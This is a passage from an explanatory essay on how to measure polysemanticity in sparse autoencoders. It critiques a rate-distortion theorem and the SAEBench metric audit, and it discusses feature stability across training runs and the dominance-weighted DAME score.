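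*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 features and trains 35 SAEs on it, each with 4,096 latents. It adds SAEs with random weights, one with shuffled output directions, and an "oracle" whose latents are the first 4,096 true features. These controls would also be useful for testing diversity measures. The oracle should score exactly 1 concept per latent, but a count based on labelled inputs could easily give more. For example, a perfect latent for poodles fires only on inputs that also contain the concept "dog", so a count that includes every concept present would give it two concepts in equal shares.

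Shuffling the output directions would not change that count, because each latent would still fire on the same inputs. *P* would not change either, because the dictionary would contain the same directions in a different order. But a latent that fires for cats might now add the "car" direction to the reconstruction. Neither measure would detect this, because neither depends on whether a latent's input and output belong to the same concept.

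Reconstruction error can't replace a test against known concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on data generated from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with the correct number of latents and average number active. Three of the four SAE types explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one setting.

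### What monosemanticity costs

Mencattini and colleagues also try to work out how polysemanticity must behave when the concepts are unknown. They call the average number of active latents the rate and the reconstruction error the distortion. They focus on the lowest rate an SAE can achieve while keeping distortion and polysemanticity each below a set limit. They prove that lowering either limit never lowers this rate.

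The proof is short. A stricter limit removes SAEs from the permitted set and adds none, so the lowest rate in the set cannot fall. This argument uses no property of polysemanticity, and it would also hold if *P* were the number of letters in the SAE's file name. It also doesn't show that greater monosemanticity always requires a higher rate, since the lowest rate may stay the same. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that the increase can be zero for some data, though they also write that tightening monosemanticity "is never a free lunch".

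The calculation of rate and distortion assumes that concepts are at right angles to each other, that each is either present or absent, and that latents write whole concepts. For each concept in an input, a monosemantic SAE either uses a latent, which adds 1 to the rate, or leaves the concept out, which adds 1 to the squared error. The rate and the distortion therefore add up to the average number of concepts per input. If that average is 5, a monosemantic SAE with a rate of 3 has a distortion of 2.

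A latent that represents two concepts can do better than a monosemantic one if the concepts often occur together. Suppose an SAE has only two latents for three concepts: thunder, lightning and cars. Thunder is the rarest, so the best monosemantic SAE leaves it out. If we replace the lightning latent with one that fires only when thunder and lightning are both present, and reconstructs both, we remove an error whenever the two occur together and add one whenever lightning occurs alone. The joint latent is better if more than half of the texts that mention lightning also mention thunder. This condition is a simpler form of one of the paper's inequalities.

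Mencattini and colleagues stress that joint occurrence matters, not correlation. The example gives little support for this distinction when concepts are sparse, because thunder and lightning are positively correlated if thunder appears in fewer than half of all texts but in more than half of those that mention lightning. The paper also says that feature splitting can arise in such small dictionaries, for instance with one latent for thunder and lightning together and another for lightning alone. Under the paper's inequalities, this pair would be optimal only if thunder and lightning occurred together more often than cars occurred at all, which is impossible when thunder is the rarest concept. Splitting can be optimal if only one latent may be active at a time.

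They also trained TopK SAEs on 20 concepts in six dimensions, varying the strength of a penalty on polysemanticity. Lower polysemanticity came with more active latents or a larger error, so the trade-off occurs in trained SAEs as well as in the simplified calculation.

An SAE with too few latents combines concepts that usually appear together, and such concepts are often related. Superposition is supposed to mix concepts that rarely appear together, so cars and dogs can share neurons in a layer. *P* treats both kinds of mixture alike, whereas the Leinster–Cobbold measure would count the joint latent for thunder and lightning as only 1.11 concepts if their similarity were 0.8.

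### An audit of nine metrics

Mencattini and colleagues then use their theorem to check nine metrics from SAEBench, a public suite of tests for SAEs. They look at pairs in which the first SAE has lower rate and distortion than the second, or is lower on one and ties on the other. In their view, a valid measure should never rate the first SAE as less polysemantic than the second. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of seven metrics puts in the wrong order, for two types of SAE trained on the language model Gemma. Random scores would put 50 percent in the wrong order.

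| Metric | What it tests | TopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | Whether a written description of a latent predicts when it fires | 89% | 99% |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject only | 76% | 79% |
| SCR | Whether removing latents removes a spurious correlation | 61% | 86% |
| TPP | Whether removing one class's latents spares the other classes | 53% | 86% |
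| Absorption | Whether narrower latents take over part of a concept | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | Whether several latents divide one concept | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse Probing | Whether very few latents are enough to detect a concept | 35% | 71% |

Sparse Probing does best on TopK SAEs but still gets 35 percent of the pairs wrong. AutoInterp, which relies on a language model and is the most expensive of the nine, does worst. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used metric clearly tracks polysemanticity.

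The theorem doesn't support this test. It limits the best SAE that could exist within a given budget, but implies nothing about how two particular SAEs compare. An SAE may learn mixed latents even when its budget is large enough for monosemantic ones. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives an example with known features, about 11 of which are present at a time. An SAE with 11 active latents learned the features exactly, while one with 18 learned some degenerate mixtures. If the second SAE also had the larger error, ranking the pair by true polysemanticity would give the order that the test counts as wrong.

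Applying the theorem correctly would mean taking the lowest score among all SAEs within each budget. That minimum can never rise as the budget grows, whatever the score measures, so every metric would pass. Mencattini and colleagues call their criterion necessary but not sufficient, but it isn't necessary either when used as a test of pairs.

The choice of pairs makes the problem worse. Within one family of SAEs, using more latents per input normally reduces the error, so neither of two SAEs beats the other on both counts. An SAE that does beat another on both is often simply better, for instance because its dictionary is larger, and the audit then requires it to be at least as polysemantic as the other. In the first-letter task, for example, latents were more precise in the larger of two equally sparse TopK SAEs. If the larger one also had the lower error, as one would expect, precision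 would fail the audit on this pair. AutoInterp's 89 percent may therefore mostly reflect that better SAEs have latents that are easier to describe.

The audit does show that the metrics disagree. On TopK SAEs, AutoInterp reverses 89 percent of the pairs and Sparse Probing only 35 percent, so the two metrics must disagree on more than half of the pairs and can't both track polysemanticity closely.

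A more direct reason to doubt AutoInterp is that a latent with five unrelated concepts can get a high score if its description lists all five, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out. The score measures whether people can describe a latent's behaviour, regardless of how many concepts the description covers.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

A species list is more credible if a second survey of the same wood finds the same species. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on one layer of Pythia-70M, using three random starting points for each setting. They call a latent stable if both of the other runs contain a latent whose direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. After a billion tokens of training, the results depended heavily on *k*, the number of latents active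 at once:

| *k* | Latents that fire regularly | Stable latents, out of all 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Most latents never fire at *k* = 256, but this explains only part of the drop, since only about 16 percent of the active ones are stable. Adjusting the threshold for each *k* didn't close the gap either.

A cosine of 0.7 is a fairly loose criterion for a match. If one of the two latents pointed exactly along a true concept, the other could contribute 0.51 to *P*, as much as an equal mixture of two concepts. Most matches are much closer, however. At *k* = 64 and 128, the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation. All runs used the same data in the same order, which probably makes the latents look more reproducible than they are.

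Ecologists estimate how many species exist from repeat surveys. The same method can be tried here, though Lim and colleagues do not do so. If each run finds any given concept with probability *c*, a concept found in one run will appear in both of the others with probability *c*². At *k* = 64, about 66 percent of the active latents are stable, so *c* is about 0.81. The 7,970 active latents would then be 81 percent of about 9,800 concepts. At *k* = 256, the same calculation gives about 4,400. Both totals are for the same layer, so at least one must be wrong. The calculation assumes that every latent is a real concept and that all concepts are equally easy to find, and neither is likely to be true.

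The concepts an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of the latents strictly matched a latent in the reference, rising to 29 percent with 50 million tokens. An SAE can therefore seem finished by the usual measures while its list of concepts is still changing. AutoInterp scores don't reliably show this, because they were sometimes higher with less data.

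Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data should lead two runs to the same latents under four conditions. Both runs must minimise the same loss, the samples must represent the same population, training must approach the best solution, and there must be only one best set of latents, apart from their order. The last condition is the most in doubt, since two dictionaries that divide the same concepts differently could have equal losses. In that case, more data would not determine which one an SAE learns.

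Reproducible latents can still be polysemantic. In *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE with too few active latents mixed features that tend to occur together into every latent. This mixing comes from correlations in the data, so another run would probably learn similar mixtures. The high stability at *k* = 64 is therefore not evidence that those latents are cleaner than the ones at *k* = 256.

Two SAE runs may also give similar counts when they learn different latents, just as two surveys of a forest can find different rare species and still give similar estimates of its diversity. To test this, a researcher could calculate the Hill numbers of several runs and compare them at each order. They should be closer at high orders if the unstable latents have small shares, as Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest.

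### Which latents the average counts

Even if a measure worked for each latent, its values would still have to be combined into a score for the whole SAE. *P* gives every latent the same weight, a practice that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* criticises. That paper instead weights each latent by its mean dominance, which is its share of the total activation of all latents on each input, averaged over inputs. These weights add up to 1, so they are much like the shares used by Bereska and colleagues, except that every input counts equally.

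Its score, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), starts by sorting an SAE's latents by dominance and sampling 20 from each quarter. A language model sees the 20 text excerpts that activate a latent most and describes what they share in at most 15 words. Using only that description, it then ranks three other excerpts, one with high, one with medium and one with low activation. A latent's score *s* is the fraction of questions in which all three are in the right order, so guessing would give about 17 percent. The score of the SAE is

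DAME = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

where *w*ᵢ is the dominance of latent *i* divided by the total dominance of the sampled latents.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter averaged 61.8 percent and the rest averaged 64.1 percent. The dominant quarter did worse in 65 percent of the SAEs. The gap was largest for BatchTopK SAEs, at 5.9 percentage points. It was slightly reversed for two other types, and also reversed for a group of SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small. The pattern is uncertain in larger models. The dominant quarter did worse in 75 percent of the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42 to 50 percent of those for three Qwen3 models.

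For a typical SAE, the weighting therefore makes little difference. If the dominant quarter had 90 percent of the total dominance, the weighted score would be about 62.0 percent, compared with an unweighted mean of 63.5 percent. The difference can be large for individual SAEs, such as a BatchTopK SAE for Pythia-160M that scored 50.5 percent in its dominant quarter and 70.1 percent elsewhere. Its unweighted mean is 65.2 percent, but with the same 90 percent weighting its score would be 52.5 percent.

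It is less clear that the gap reflects polysemanticity. A single concept can be hard to describe in 15 words, while a latent with several concepts should benefit from a longer description that can list them. Raising the limit to 60 words improved scores slightly overall, but the gap stayed between 4 and 5 points. This evidence is limited because the descriptions grew only from 23 to 35 words and were still based on the strongest activations, where a second concept may not appear.

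Tests with known concepts give better support. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* compared each latent's activation with single concepts and with pairs in 105 SAEs trained on artificial data with 128 concepts. For dominant latents, the best "A or B" pair had an average correlation of 0.62, against 0.45 for the best single concept. For the other latents, the figures were 0.36 and 0.27. One would expect a polysemantic latent to respond to either of two concepts.

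Choosing between a weighted and an unweighted mean resembles choosing *q* in a Hill number. If each latent is weighted by its share of total activation raised to the power *q*, all latents count equally at *q* = 0, and each counts in proportion to its share at *q* = 1, as in DAME. Suppose ten latents split half of the total activation equally and each score 50 percent, while 990 others split the other half equally and each score 70 percent. The average is 69.8 percent at *q* = 0, 60 percent at *q* = 1 and 50.2 percent at *q* = 2.

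The best choice of weights depends on the purpose, just as the best order does for Hill numbers. Someone tracing how a model usually computes its output needs the dominant latents to be monosemantic, which favors proportional weights. These weights also have the advantage of matching alpha diversity at order 1, which averages entropy over components in the same way.

Dominant latents are also more often near-duplicates of one another. In the median SAE, the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many duplicates per latent as the average active latent, counting two latents as duplicates if their output directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. As with feature splitting, a higher *q* would not remove these duplicates from a count of the layer's features, so the count would have to account for their similarity.

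It is sometimes unclear how to measure similarity. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Their output directions have a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely by a similar amount. An equal mixture of the two would count as 1.96 concepts if similarity were based on how often they fire on the same tokens, but as 1.15 if it were based on the cosine of their output directions.
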